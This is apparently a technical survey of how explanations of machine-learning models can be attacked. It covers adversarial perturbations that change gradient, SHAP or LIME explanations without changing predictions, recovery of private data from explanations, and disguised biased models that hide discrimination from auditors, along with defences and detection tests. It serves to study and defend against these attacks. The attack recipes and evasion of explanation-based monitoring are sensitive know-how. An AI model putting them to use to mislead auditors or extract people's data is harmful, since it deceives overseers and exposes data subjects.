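# Robustness and privacy of AI explanations: adversarial perturbations, leaks of private data, and defences

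## Model explanations and the two ways they can be attacked

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that develops methods for showing why a model produced a particular output. Banks, hospitals and insurers use models with thousands or millions of internal numbers, and nobody can read the reason for a refusal or a diagnosis directly from them. An explanation method, or explainer, computes something shorter, such as a score for each item on an application form. Developers use explanations to find faults in a model, auditors use them to look for discrimination, and people use them to understand or dispute decisions about themselves.

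European law now requires some of these explanations. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, argued that the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, contained no legally binding right to one. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled on the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile operator had turned away after an automated credit assessment. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer is entitled to an explanation good enough to understand and challenge the decision. If an explanation would include other people's data, the company must pass the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing rights, according to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*.

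Attackers can exploit a model's explanations in two ways. In manipulation, they alter the explanation while the prediction stays the same, so that readers believe a false reason for the prediction. In leakage, they work out private facts from a correct explanation.

### One loan application, seven explanations

Suppose a woman applies for a loan. She earns £30,000 a year, owes £10,000 and has been in her job for 5.1 years. These three features make up the input, x. The bank's model, f, gives her a score:

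f(x) = 0.10 + 0.01 × income − 0.02 × debt + 0.03 × years in job

Income and debt are in thousands of pounds, and years in the job count only up to five. The bank lends to applicants who score 0.50 or above. Her score is 0.10 + 0.30 − 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35, so the bank refuses her. This invented model is far simpler than real ones, so a reader can check most of the explanations by hand.

The explanation of her case is written e(x). *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations, defines it as a function of the trained model, the input and any other resources the explainer needs. Those resources can include other people's records.

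The **input gradient** is the rate at which the score changes as each feature changes. The explainer takes x and the model's derivatives and returns one number per feature: +0.01 per £1,000 of income, −0.02 per £1,000 of debt, and 0 for years in the job, because extra years no longer add to her score. The zero is correct for a small change, but her years in the job still contribute 0.15 to her score.

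**Integrated gradients.** Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed this method to cure that fault. The user picks a baseline input b, for instance an applicant with zeros everywhere. The explainer moves in a straight line from b to x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance each feature has travelled:

eᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

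Integrated gradients uses an input x, a baseline b and the model's gradients at points along the line between them (20 to 300 points, by Sundararajan and colleagues' estimate). It gives each feature a number, and these numbers add up to f(x) − f(b), the difference between the model's outputs for x and b.

**SHAP.** Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the average prediction instead of a chosen baseline. The explainer reveals the applicant's features one at a time and records how far the expected score moves at each step. Because the size of a step can depend on the order, SHAP averages over every order, of which three features have six. In symbols,

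eᵢ(x) = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where M is the number of features, S runs over the groups of features that leave out i, and v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known. SHAP takes in x, a set of reference applicants and the model's answers to queries. It puts out one number per feature, and these add up to the gap between her score and the average. The number of groups doubles with each added feature, so software usually estimates the sum. Let the reference applicants earn £40,000 on average, owe £8,000 and have three countable years in their jobs, which makes the average score 0.43.

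| Feature | Input gradient | Integrated gradients, from zero | SHAP, from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, £30,000 | +0.01 per £1,000 | +0.30 | −0.10 |
| Debt, £10,000 | −0.02 per £1,000 | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| Years in job, 5.1 | 0 | +0.15 | +0.06 |
| Sum | none | 0.25 = 0.35 − 0.10 | −0.08 = 0.35 − 0.43 |

Her income adds 0.30 in the column that compares it with having no income, and subtracts 0.10 in the column that compares it with the average applicant's. Both figures are correct, so explanations of the same decision can disagree even without an attacker.

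**LIME.** *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces a method that needs no access to the model's interior. LIME makes many altered copies of the application x, scores each one with the model f, and gives more weight to copies closer to x. It then fits a simple model g, usually linear with few features, to the weighted scores. Formally, it picks the g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L measures the disagreement between g and f under the closeness weights πₓ, and Ω penalises complexity. The weights in g are the explanation, and they depend on how far the user lets the copies differ from x. If every copy of this application kept more than five years in the job, a fit on the raw numbers would reproduce the input gradient, but including copies with shorter employment would give the job a positive weight.

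**Counterfactual.** Had she earned £45,000, the bank would have lent to her. Wachter and colleagues, whose loan example supplies both income figures, proposed explanations of this form because a person can act on them without understanding the model. The explainer takes in x, a target score t and a measure of distance d, and puts out a second application, c. It searches for the c that minimises

λ(f(c) − t)² + d(x, c)

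and raises λ until f(c) is close enough to t. Wachter and colleagues' preferred distance divides the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread in the data, then adds up the results. With a spread of £10,000 for income and £4,000 for debt, earning £15,000 more costs 1.5, while owing £7,500 less costs 1.875. Both changes would bring the score to 0.50, and the explainer returns the cheaper one.

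**Most influential training examples.** The explanations so far take the model as given. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, trace a prediction back to the data behind it, by estimating how the prediction would change if one past borrower had been missing from the training set. The direct test is to retrain the model without that borrower, but repeating this for every borrower is usually infeasible, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes. Koh and Liang's approximation puts the change in her score from removing record z, one of n, at about

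(1/n) ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the training loss, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and all derivatives are with respect to the model's internal parameters. The explainer takes in the training data and those parameters, and outputs one number per training record. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining. The theory assumes a loss with a single minimum, which deep networks lack. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that training a deep network twice on identical data can yield different models, so a record's influence is a shift in the distribution of possible models. A bank that used this method might show the applicant the three past borrowers who mattered most to her score, which would reveal their records to her.

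**Global surrogate.** The bank can also query f on thousands of applications and train a small decision tree to give the same answers. The explainer takes those applications and answers as input and outputs the tree, which is meant to imitate f on every application. One branch might refuse anyone who earns under £40,000 and owes more than £5,000, which would account for this applicant's refusal. But the tree doesn't always match f. It would refuse someone with an income of £39,000, debts of £6,000 and five years in a job, although f scores that person 0.52 and grants the loan.

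### Manipulation

From here on, x′ denotes a perturbed input, which is a copy of x with a small change. In *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, Baniecki and Biecek (2023) define the basic attack as changing x to x′ so that f(x′) ≈ f(x) but e(x′) differs from e(x). This x′ is not a counterfactual, because a counterfactual changes the prediction. The two are still related. The standard attack on predictions is to find the smallest change that flips the model's prediction, and Wachter and colleagues observe that this is essentially a search for a counterfactual.

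An attacker may need to change the input only slightly. In the loan model, if the applicant's time in her job changes from 5.1 years to 4.9, her score falls from 0.35 to 0.347 and the bank still refuses her. But the gradient for years in the job jumps from 0 to 0.03 per year, so a feature that seemed irrelevant now has the largest gradient of the three features. Integrated gradients and SHAP each move by only 0.003. The harm depends on the explainer and on the shape of the model near x. The kink at five years is easy to see in this model, but in a neural network attackers look for such places by following the gradient of the explanation itself.

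The attacker wants to mislead whoever reads the explanation. *A View on Vulnerabilites*, by Pachl, Langer and colleagues, gives the example of a CT scan altered so that the diagnosis stays the same but the highlighted region moves, which could lead a radiologist to take a biopsy from the wrong place. Most of the published attacks reviewed in the paper assume that the attacker knows the model's design, its weights and the explainer, so the attackers are likely to be developers or other insiders. Someone with that much access can also change the model or the data, and the term "explanation attack" covers those cases too.

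### Leakage, and whose data leaks

An explanation can leak private data without anyone tampering with it. Suppose a stranger obtains the applicant's SHAP values and knows from other queries that the model's weight on income is 0.01 per £1,000 and that average income is £40,000. Her SHAP value for income is −0.10, so 0.01 × (income − 40) = −0.10, and her income is £30,000. A more accurate explanation would not have protected her, because this calculation gives her true income only if the SHAP value is accurate.

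Oksuz and colleagues recommend naming three parties in each case: the caller, who requests the explanation; the data subject, whose record it explains; and the attacker. A loan applicant who asks why she was refused is both caller and data subject. If a loan officer asks on her behalf, the officer is the caller. The attacker may be a caller who submits someone else's details to see the explanation, or someone who steals the applicant's explanation letter without ever querying the bank about her.

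Two kinds of record are at risk. A training record is one person's data in the set the bank used to build the model. A query record is the data of the person whose case the bank is explaining. The applicant's form is a query record today, and it may also become a training record if she later borrows and the bank retrains its model. Which defences can help depends on which kind of record is under attack. The stranger recovered the applicant's query record, and the same calculation would have worked on a model that was not trained on her data. Differential privacy in training does not prevent this attack, because it only limits the effect of any one training record on the model.

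Attackers pursue these records mainly through membership inference and reconstruction, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists as separate privacy attacks. Membership inference decides whether a given record was in the training set. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, describe it as a game in which a referee trains a model, then tosses a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training set or a fresh one. The attacker must tell which it is. Membership alone can reveal private information, for example that a person has defaulted, if a lender built its model only from customers who had. Reconstruction recovers all or part of a private record, such as the applicant's income or a field like sex that the explanation never mentions. In a third attack, model extraction, the attacker copies the model. This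 mainly harms the bank, but the copy can help with the other two attacks.

### Measuring a privacy attack

*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019), the first extensive study of membership leaks through explanations, tested attackers on sets in which half the records were training records, so guessing would be 50% accurate. Accuracy, the obvious measure of membership inference, can hide the most serious attacks. For example, two attackers might each try to pick out the members from a group of 20,000 people, half of whom have records in the training set.

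| | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Accuracy | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious attacker | 100 | 10 | 50.45% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Bold attacker | 6,000 | 4,000 | 60% | 60% | 40% |

The true-positive rate is the share of members whom the attacker flags as members, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members flagged as members. The cautious attacker's accuracy is barely better than random guessing. But 100 of the 110 people it flags are members, compared with six in ten of those the bold attacker flags, so the cautious attacker can identify particular people as members with some confidence.

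Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. They tested a simple attack that flags records as members if the model makes the smallest errors on them. On an image classifier, the attack was 60% accurate overall but only 48% accurate on the 1% of images it ranked most likely to be members. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found no members. This way of reporting has become the convention, and *LeakBoost* (2026), which presents a newer attack, still follows it. Many papers also give the AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. Random guessing scores 0.5. More than half of an attack's AUC can come from false-positive rates above 50%, which are useless to a real attacker.

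Even an attack with a low false-positive rate can flag mostly non-members outside the laboratory, where members may be rare. If the same 10,000 members were among a million other people, the cautious attacker would flag 100 members and 1,000 non-members.

For reconstruction, researchers report the average error in the recovered numbers, the share of fields recovered, or the similarity between a recovered image and the original. Oksuz and colleagues warn that a low average error can hide the fact that one sensitive field was recovered exactly. Researchers also need to compare the result with what an attacker could guess anyway. A stranger who assumed that the applicant earned the average £40,000 would be only £10,000 out.

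For any attack that uses an explanation, marginal leakage is the attacker's success with both the prediction and the explanation, minus the same attacker's success with the prediction alone. If the cautious attacker could find 60 members without explanations, with the same ten false alarms, then the explanations raise the true-positive rate from 0.6% to 1%, and the marginal leakage is 0.4 percentage points. Oksuz and colleagues found that many studies also change the attack procedure when they add the explanation, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gain the explanation caused.

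## How a small change to the input changes the explanation

The model f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) returns the larger of its two input features. At (1.00, 0.99) the output is 1.00 and the gradient with respect to the input is (1, 0), so only the first feature seems to matter. At (0.99, 1.00) the output is still 1.00, but the gradient is (0, 1), so only the second feature seems to matter. Each feature has changed by 0.01, and each explanation is correct for its own input.

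Integrated gradients was stable at the kink in the loan model, but here it flips too. With a baseline of zero, it gives (1.00, 0) for the first input and (0, 1.00) for the second, because the straight line from zero to either input never crosses the point where the two features are equal. SHAP with an all-zero reference gives (0.505, 0.495) and (0.495, 0.505), so the features swap ranks but their scores hardly change.

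Neural networks have many such kinks. Many networks pass each internal value z through a function called ReLU, max(0, z). The example is a small ReLU network, since max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂). A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into regions and applies a different linear formula in each. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey of explainers, describes the prediction as piecewise linear and the attribution as piecewise constant. When an input crosses from one region to the next, the gradient jumps although the prediction changes gradually.

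### Searching for the worst small change

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to cause the largest harm within a size limit. Researchers first used such changes to make image classifiers give wrong labels. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, kept the label and attacked the explanation. Write δ for the change, so that x′ = x + δ. The attacker looks for the δ that

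maximises D(e(x), e(x + δ)), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i and the same predicted label for x + δ as for x

where D measures how much the explanation has changed and ε is the size limit. Ghorbani and colleagues gave D three forms, one for each aim an attacker might have:

- The **top-k attack** lowers the total score of the k pixels that originally ranked highest.
- The **mass-centre attack** moves the explanation's centre of mass, which is the average position of the pixels weighted by their scores, as far as it can.
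- The **targeted attack** raises the total score inside a region that the attacker picks. In one example the network still correctly recognised a trailer truck, but the explanation highlighted a cloud above it.

All three use the same search. The attacker starts from x, finds the direction in which D grows fastest, moves every pixel a fixed step that way, and pulls back any pixel that has gone past the limit. After 300 rounds, the attacker keeps the image with the largest D among those that still have the original label.

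The search needs to know how the explanation changes as the pixels change. When the explanation is a gradient, that means taking the model's second derivatives, which in a ReLU network are zero almost everywhere. At (1.00, 0.99) in the example, the explanation is (1, 0) for every nearby input, so the attacker has no slope to follow even though the jump is less than 0.01 away. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore ran the search on a copy of the network in which a smooth curve, softplus, replaces ReLU:

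softplus_β(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz))

The larger β is, the more closely the curve follows ReLU. The images found this way also worked against the original ReLU network.

The attacks targeted input gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that passes scores backwards through the network based on how much each unit's activation differs from its activation on a reference image. The main test used 512 correctly classified photographs from the standard ImageNet collection, and a second test used the much smaller images in CIFAR-10. The two measures of similarity between explanations were the rank correlation, which is 1 if all pixels keep their order and near 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and the overlap between the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after the attack.

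None of the attacks changed a label, and the network's confidence hardly moved. Random noise that shifted every pixel up or down by 8 brightness levels out of 255 left, on average, less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels in the top 1,000 for all three explainers. The top-k and mass-centre attacks reduced both measures much further. The overlap measure is strict, because it fell this far under random noise even though the noise reshuffled small pockets of pixels without substantially changing the overall shape of the map. Movement of the centre of mass best matched what people perceive as a changed explanation, and the mass-centre attack produced the most visible changes.

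Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three explainers to attack, but *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) applied the same kind of attack to normally trained networks and found their integrated-gradients maps very fragile.

Explanations that point to training examples are also vulnerable. Ghorbani and colleagues trained the last layer of an image network on 1,000 photographs to tell roses from sunflowers, then used Koh and Liang's influence functions to rank the training photographs by their influence on each prediction. The attack changed the input image in a single step, in the direction that most reduced the influence of the top three photographs. With changes of 8 brightness levels, only two of the five most influential photographs stayed in the top five on average, and the rank correlation with the original ordering fell to about zero. Random noise of about 10 levels left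 the correlation at 0.8. In one case the network became more confident that the image showed a sunflower, while the most influential photographs changed from sunflowers to pink and red roses.

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility to curved functions with many inputs. A small change δ alters the gradient by about Hδ, where H is the matrix of the model's second derivatives with respect to the input. A purely linear model has H = 0, so its gradient never moves. The simplest vulnerable model applies one curved function g to a weighted sum, f(x) = g(wᵀx), and each feature's gradient then changes by the relative amount

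(wᵀδ) × g″(wᵀx) / g′(wᵀx)

An attacker who moves every feature by ε in the direction of its weight's sign makes wᵀδ equal to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the weights are all equal and their squares add up to 1, this is ε√d for d features. That comes to 1.7ε for a loan form with three features and about 390ε for a colour photograph with 150,000 numbers, so changes too small to see in any one pixel can add up to a large wᵀδ.

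This model can't show a complete explanation attack, however. All its gradients grow or shrink by the same factor, so the features keep their order, and the step that disturbs the gradients most also changes the prediction most. Ghorbani and colleagues showed that these two steps point in different directions in a two-layer network. In tests on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, they found that the direction that most disturbs the explanation can be perpendicular to the one that most changes the prediction. An attacker can then change the explanation without changing the prediction.

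The explanation changes because the network's sensitivity differs between the original and perturbed inputs. A gradient measures that sensitivity at one exact input, and it does so correctly both before and after the attack. A more faithful explainer would therefore not solve the problem, because it would have to show the same change.

### Making the explanation say anything

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the whole explanation. In their opening example, the highlighted pixels spell out "this explanation was manipulated". The attacker looks for the image x′ that minimises

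‖e(x′) − e*‖² + γ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

The first term moves the explanation towards e*, the explanation the attacker wants. The second keeps the model's output close to the original, and γ sets how strictly it does so. As before, the search uses softplus in place of ReLU, and the final test uses the original network. The formula doesn't limit the size of the change to the image, so Dombrowski and colleagues compared the altered images with the originals afterwards and found them very similar.

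The attack was tested on six explainers, with 100 images for each. Three of the explainers build directly on gradients: the input gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients. The other three, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and pattern attribution, pass scores backwards through the network by modified rules. Each run took two random ImageNet photographs and altered one until its explanation matched the other's. A photograph of a dog, for instance, received the explanation of a photograph of a cat.

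Every altered image kept its label, and the explanations closely resembled their targets. The median change in the network's output, taken over all the class probabilities together, was about 0.001, so somebody who monitored only the outputs would have seen almost no change. The attack gave comparable results on three other network designs and also worked on CIFAR-10.

### The curvature bound

Dombrowski and colleagues also proved a limit on how much such an attack can change the explanation. All inputs with the same output as x form a surface, much as all points at the same height form a contour line on a map. The gradient at any point is perpendicular to this surface. An attacker who keeps the output fixed has to move along the surface, and the gradient's direction changes only where the surface bends. Curvature measures how quickly that direction changes as the input moves.

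The theorem concerns the gradient scaled to length 1, n(x) = ∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖, which keeps the relative importance of the features. For two nearby inputs x and x′ with the same output,

‖n(x) − n(x′)‖ ≤ λs ≤ βCs

where λ is the largest curvature of the surface in the neighbourhood, s is the length of the shortest path from x to x′ along the surface, β is the sharpness of the softplus curve, and C depends on the network's weights. To see why the first inequality holds, divide the path into tiny steps. On each step the gradient can turn by at most λ times the length of the step, and the steps add up to s. The second holds because softplus's own second derivative is proportional to β, which limits how sharply the whole network can bend. The proof requires a softplus network whose gradient doesn't shrink to zero nearby.

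In the max(x₁, x₂) example, the surface where f = 1 is a right-angled corner. The path from (1.00, 0.99) goes up to (1.00, 1.00) and then left to (0.99, 1.00). It is only 0.02 long, but the gradient turns by 90 degrees because the curvature at the corner is infinite. Replacing ReLU with softplus rounds the corner, and the largest curvature is then β/√2.

| β | Gradient at (1.00, 0.99) | Largest curvature, λ | Bound, λs | Actual change in n |
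|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.502, 0.498) | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | (0.73, 0.27) | 71 | 1.04 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | (1.00, 0.00) | 707 | 13 | 1.41 |

With β = 1, both features get nearly equal scores at both inputs, and the explanation is stable. Smoothing defences rely on this stability. With β = 1,000, the explanation flips almost completely, and the bound of 13 is useless because two arrows of length 1 are never more than 2 apart. Low curvature therefore guarantees a stable explanation, but an attack may not exist even when curvature is high.

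The length of the path along the surface also matters. Two images can be close in a straight line but far apart along a winding surface, and their explanations may then differ greatly even if the surface never bends sharply.

The proof covers only the input gradient. Dombrowski and colleagues expect a similar result for methods that pass scores backwards by other rules, since their attack worked on those too. In *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021) report a second proposed cause, a gap between what the model computes and what the explainer captures. They leave open whether this applies to models that learn to classify and explain at the same time. The two accounts are compatible, though geometry alone is enough to explain the change in the max(x₁, x₂) example.

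### Attacks without the model's gradients

The attacks described so far need an insider's access, because they differentiate through both the network and the explainer.

Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022), in *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, used trial and error instead of gradients. Their attack, AttaXAI, needs only the probabilities and the explanation that the system returns for each image. It adds random noise to the image to make a batch of variants, submits them, and scores each one on how close its explanation is to the target explanation and how little its probabilities have changed. It then shifts the centre of the noise towards the better variants and repeats the process. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues allowed up to 50,000 queries per image and tested 100 pairs of images for each combination of dataset, network and explainer, covering four networks and five explainers.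 All the altered images kept their labels, and their explanations came close to the targets. The input gradient was the easiest explainer to manipulate.

For this attack to work, a service would have to return a full explanation every time and allow tens of thousands of near-identical queries. Many runs stopped improving after about 25,000 queries. On one ImageNet network, going from 10,000 to 50,000 queries reduced the remaining error in the explanation by about a third, but roughly tripled the measured change to the image.

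A more recent attack gives up control over the final explanation in return for simplicity. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, need the model's predictions, its explanations and a stock of other images. For a photograph of a dog, the attacker finds the runner-up class, say cat, and picks the cat photograph that the model classifies most confidently. The explainer shows which pixels of the cat photograph matter most. The attacker then blends those pixels faintly into the dog photograph, in a single step:

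new pixel = (1 − α) × dog pixel + α × cat pixel

Pesce and colleagues compared this attack with random noise on two ImageNet classifiers. The table gives their results for the explainer DeepLIFT SHAP when the attacker blends in the top 10% of pixels at α = 0.06. A change of 100% means the differences between the old and new scores add up to as much as the original scores.

| Classifier | Change in explanation, EXIAA | Change in explanation, noise | Change in confidence, EXIAA | Change in confidence, noise |
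|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B16 (transformer) | 109% | 56% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 53% | 50% | 2.3% | 0.9% |

The attack clearly works on the transformer, but on ResNet-18 it does barely more damage than noise at this setting. When the attacker blends in only 5% of the pixels, noise does slightly more damage than the attack. Noise also leaves the images looking more like the originals. An attacker with very little access is therefore a threat to some models, but the ResNet-18 results mostly show again how sensitive explanations are to any disturbance.

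### Other kinds of model

Recent work has extended the attack beyond ordinary image classifiers, usually still using gradients. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) attacked CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its explanation is a heatmap of how closely each patch of the image matches a phrase. Their attack, X-Shift, makes chosen patches match an unrelated phrase more closely while keeping the overall prediction the same. They call it a "grey-box" attack because it doesn't change the model's weights, but it does use the model's gradients, which an attacker can compute because CLIP is public.

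No class probability moved by more than 0.004 in the main tests. The overlap between the most highlighted patches before and after the change, measured as shared area divided by combined area, ranged from 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet and from 0.73 to 0.87 on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs. Most of the highlighted area on Flickr30k therefore stayed where it was. Images made to fool one version of CLIP also partly fooled others, with an overlap of 0.63 in one test, so an attacker may not need the gradients of the exact model in use.

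With sound, the attacker has to keep the change inaudible. Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026), in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, attacked detectors of AI-generated music, using 100 recordings, three network designs and two explainers. They penalised any part of the added noise above an estimated hearing threshold, which depends on how much the music masks the noise. The attack distorted the explanations without changing the labels, and software measures of sound quality remained high. A standard attack without the hearing model produced audible artefacts. Dense rock and electronic tracks were the easiest to attack because they can hide more noise, and sparse classical and acoustic recordings were the hardest. This attack, too, needs second derivatives and therefore full access to the model.

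### A new prediction with the old explanation

Conversely, an attacker can change the prediction while keeping the explanation plausible. Vadillo and colleagues point out that explanations make this deception possible, because an expert may accept a wrong classification if the explanation is convincing. The attack also defeats monitoring schemes that detect tampering by sudden changes in the explanation, since they accept the prediction as long as the explanation looks normal.

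Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, tested that idea on signals such as heart recordings. An ordinary attack on the prediction slightly changes almost every point of the signal. Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, even one step of such an attack spreads importance scores outside the region that the explanation should highlight, and that the spread grows with the number of points outside that region. An auditor might notice that the explanation has become diffuse.

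Their attack, TSEF, avoids this in two stages. It first finds a few connected stretches of the signal that most affect both the prediction and the explanation. It then strengthens or weakens some of the frequencies in only those stretches, so that the change looks like a shift in a trend or rhythm. In one example, the classifier labelled a normal heart recording "abnormal" after the attack, while the explainer highlighted the region the attacker had chosen.

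The table compares TSEF with a standard attack on the prediction. Success is the share of signals to which the model gave the wrong label the attacker wanted. The match, from 0 to 1, measures how well the explanation picks out the reference region, which is either the known correct region or the top 10% of points in the original explanation. The explainer is TIMEX++, which learns to mark the important parts of a signal.

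| Data | Standard attack: success | Standard attack: match | TSEF: success | TSEF: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LowVar (synthetic) | 85% | 0.26 | 85% | 0.85 |
| ECG (heart recordings) | 95% | 0.64 | 95% | 0.71 |
| PAM (physical activity) | 60% | 0.70 | 61% | 0.88 |
| Epilepsy (brain recordings) | 19% | 0.66 | 20% | 0.91 |

On the synthetic data, a monitor that watched the explanation could have caught the standard attack, because the match was 0.79 under random noise but only 0.26 under the attack. TSEF removes that warning sign with no loss in success rate. On the heart recordings, the explanation would have given little warning of the standard attack, since random noise and the attack both gave a match of about 0.64. On the brain recordings, the explanation was well preserved, but four in five attempts to change the prediction failed.

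TSEF also requires more access than the attacks that use only outputs, because the attacker needs the gradients of both the classifier and the explainer. It therefore cannot directly attack methods such as LIME that work by sampling. Its limit on the size of the change, 10% of the signal's range, is about three times the 8 brightness levels that Ghorbani and colleagues allowed. Wang and colleagues report some early success in transferring the attack to models it was not built on, but leave an attack without gradients to future work.

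## Attacks through the model or the comparison data, and their defences

A bank that wants to hide discrimination from an auditor can produce a false explanation without tampering with anyone's application form. It builds the model, often supplies the data that the explainer uses for comparison, and may run the explainer too. It can use any of these to mislead the auditor.

### Why LIME and SHAP can miss a biased model

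LIME and SHAP explain a model by querying it, mostly with artificial inputs that don't describe real people. LIME adds random noise to each feature separately, so an applicant with small debts can end up with negative debts. SHAP hides some of the applicant's features and usually replaces them with values from a reference applicant. If the loan form also asked for age, SHAP might combine one person's age of 22 with another person's 30 years in the job. The explanation summarises the model's outputs for these artificial inputs. A model may treat them differently from real applicants' data, so it can discriminate against real applicants and still receive a harmless-looking explanation.

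Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* on three datasets: COMPAS (6,172 criminal defendants in Florida), German Credit (1,000 loan applicants), and Communities and Crime (1,994 places in the United States). For each dataset, they took a model that decided every case by one sensitive feature and made disguised versions meant to keep its decisions. In the table, "hidden" is the share of test cases in which the explainer ranked a harmless feature above the sensitive one. "Bias kept" is the share of real test cases in which the disguised model made the same decision as the biased model.

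| Data | Sensitive feature | LIME: hidden | LIME: bias kept | SHAP: hidden | SHAP: bias kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 100% | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| German Credit | Gender | 91% | 100% | 85% | 80% |
| Communities and Crime | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |

SHAP was harder to fool. The disguise always worked on the crime data, but the model no longer made a quarter of its biased decisions. SHAP values must also add up to a fixed total, so they tend to spread over several features. With two harmless features as decoys instead of one, the disguise worked in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of crime cases.

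Models disguised to fool LIME didn't fool SHAP, so an auditor gains some protection by using an explainer that the bank didn't expect. Changing LIME's settings gave no protection. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, repeated the COMPAS experiment and got nearly identical results. But all of these tests used a very crude bias, and few lenders would decide on gender alone.

### Defences for LIME and SHAP

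The disguise works only if the model can tell artificial inputs from real ones. Several defences therefore make the explainer's queries more realistic.

Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, proposed Neighbourhood SHAP, which compares the applicant x mainly with similar people. Each reference person z gets the weight

w(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

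where D is the distance between x and z on the features that SHAP has hidden, and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. Mixing the features of two similar people usually gives a plausible third person. In tests, classifiers became significantly worse at telling the mixtures from real data as σ shrank. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues then tried a disguised model on ten randomly chosen people from COMPAS. The decoy feature had no effect on Neighbourhood SHAP, and race received a larger share of the total score than under ordinary SHAP. Ten people is a small test.

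The method also changes what the scores measure. If the loan applicant's neighbours earn £32,000 on average, the SHAP value of her income shrinks from −0.10 to −0.02. A very large σ produces ordinary SHAP values, while a very small one pushes every score towards zero and makes the estimates erratic where data are sparse.

Other defences restrict or replace the artificial inputs. Baniecki and Biecek describe a version of LIME by Shrotri and colleagues in which the user states which inputs are possible. This made LIME harder to fool, and a large difference between the constrained and ordinary explanations can expose a disguised model. However, an expert must supply the constraints, and the data must be discrete. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja instead used data generators to produce more realistic samples for both LIME and SHAP.

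Blesch and colleagues replaced the values of features that SHAP leaves out with knockoffs, which are artificial variables designed to follow the same joint distribution as the originals. Baniecki and Biecek call this an effective defence, but the only test data they list for it is credit data. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) cautions that knockoffs match the real distribution only under conditions that most realistic cases don't meet.

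Chauhan and colleagues multiplied each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score, since the two explainers fail at different points. The product kept identifying the bias until the disguised model became fairly good at recognising artificial inputs, and then degraded gradually. But the disguised models were built to fool LIME or SHAP alone, and Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test needs an attacker who targets the combination.

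### Detecting a disguised model

Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, look for signs of the disguise in the model's answers. The auditor first collects real cases and records the model's decision on each. For every new query, the auditor then finds the 15 most similar real cases and computes

score = d_other / (d_other + d_same)

where d_same is the distance to the neighbours that received the same decision as the query, and d_other is the distance to those that received a different one. The score is 1 if all the neighbours received the same decision and 0 if none did. A disguised model tends to get low scores on the explainer's artificial queries, because it decides them by a different rule from the real cases around them. The auditor compares the scores on real and artificial queries, and raises an alarm if the gap between the two distributions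 exceeds a threshold.

| Data | LIME: no disguise | LIME: disguise | SHAP: no disguise | SHAP: disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.13 |

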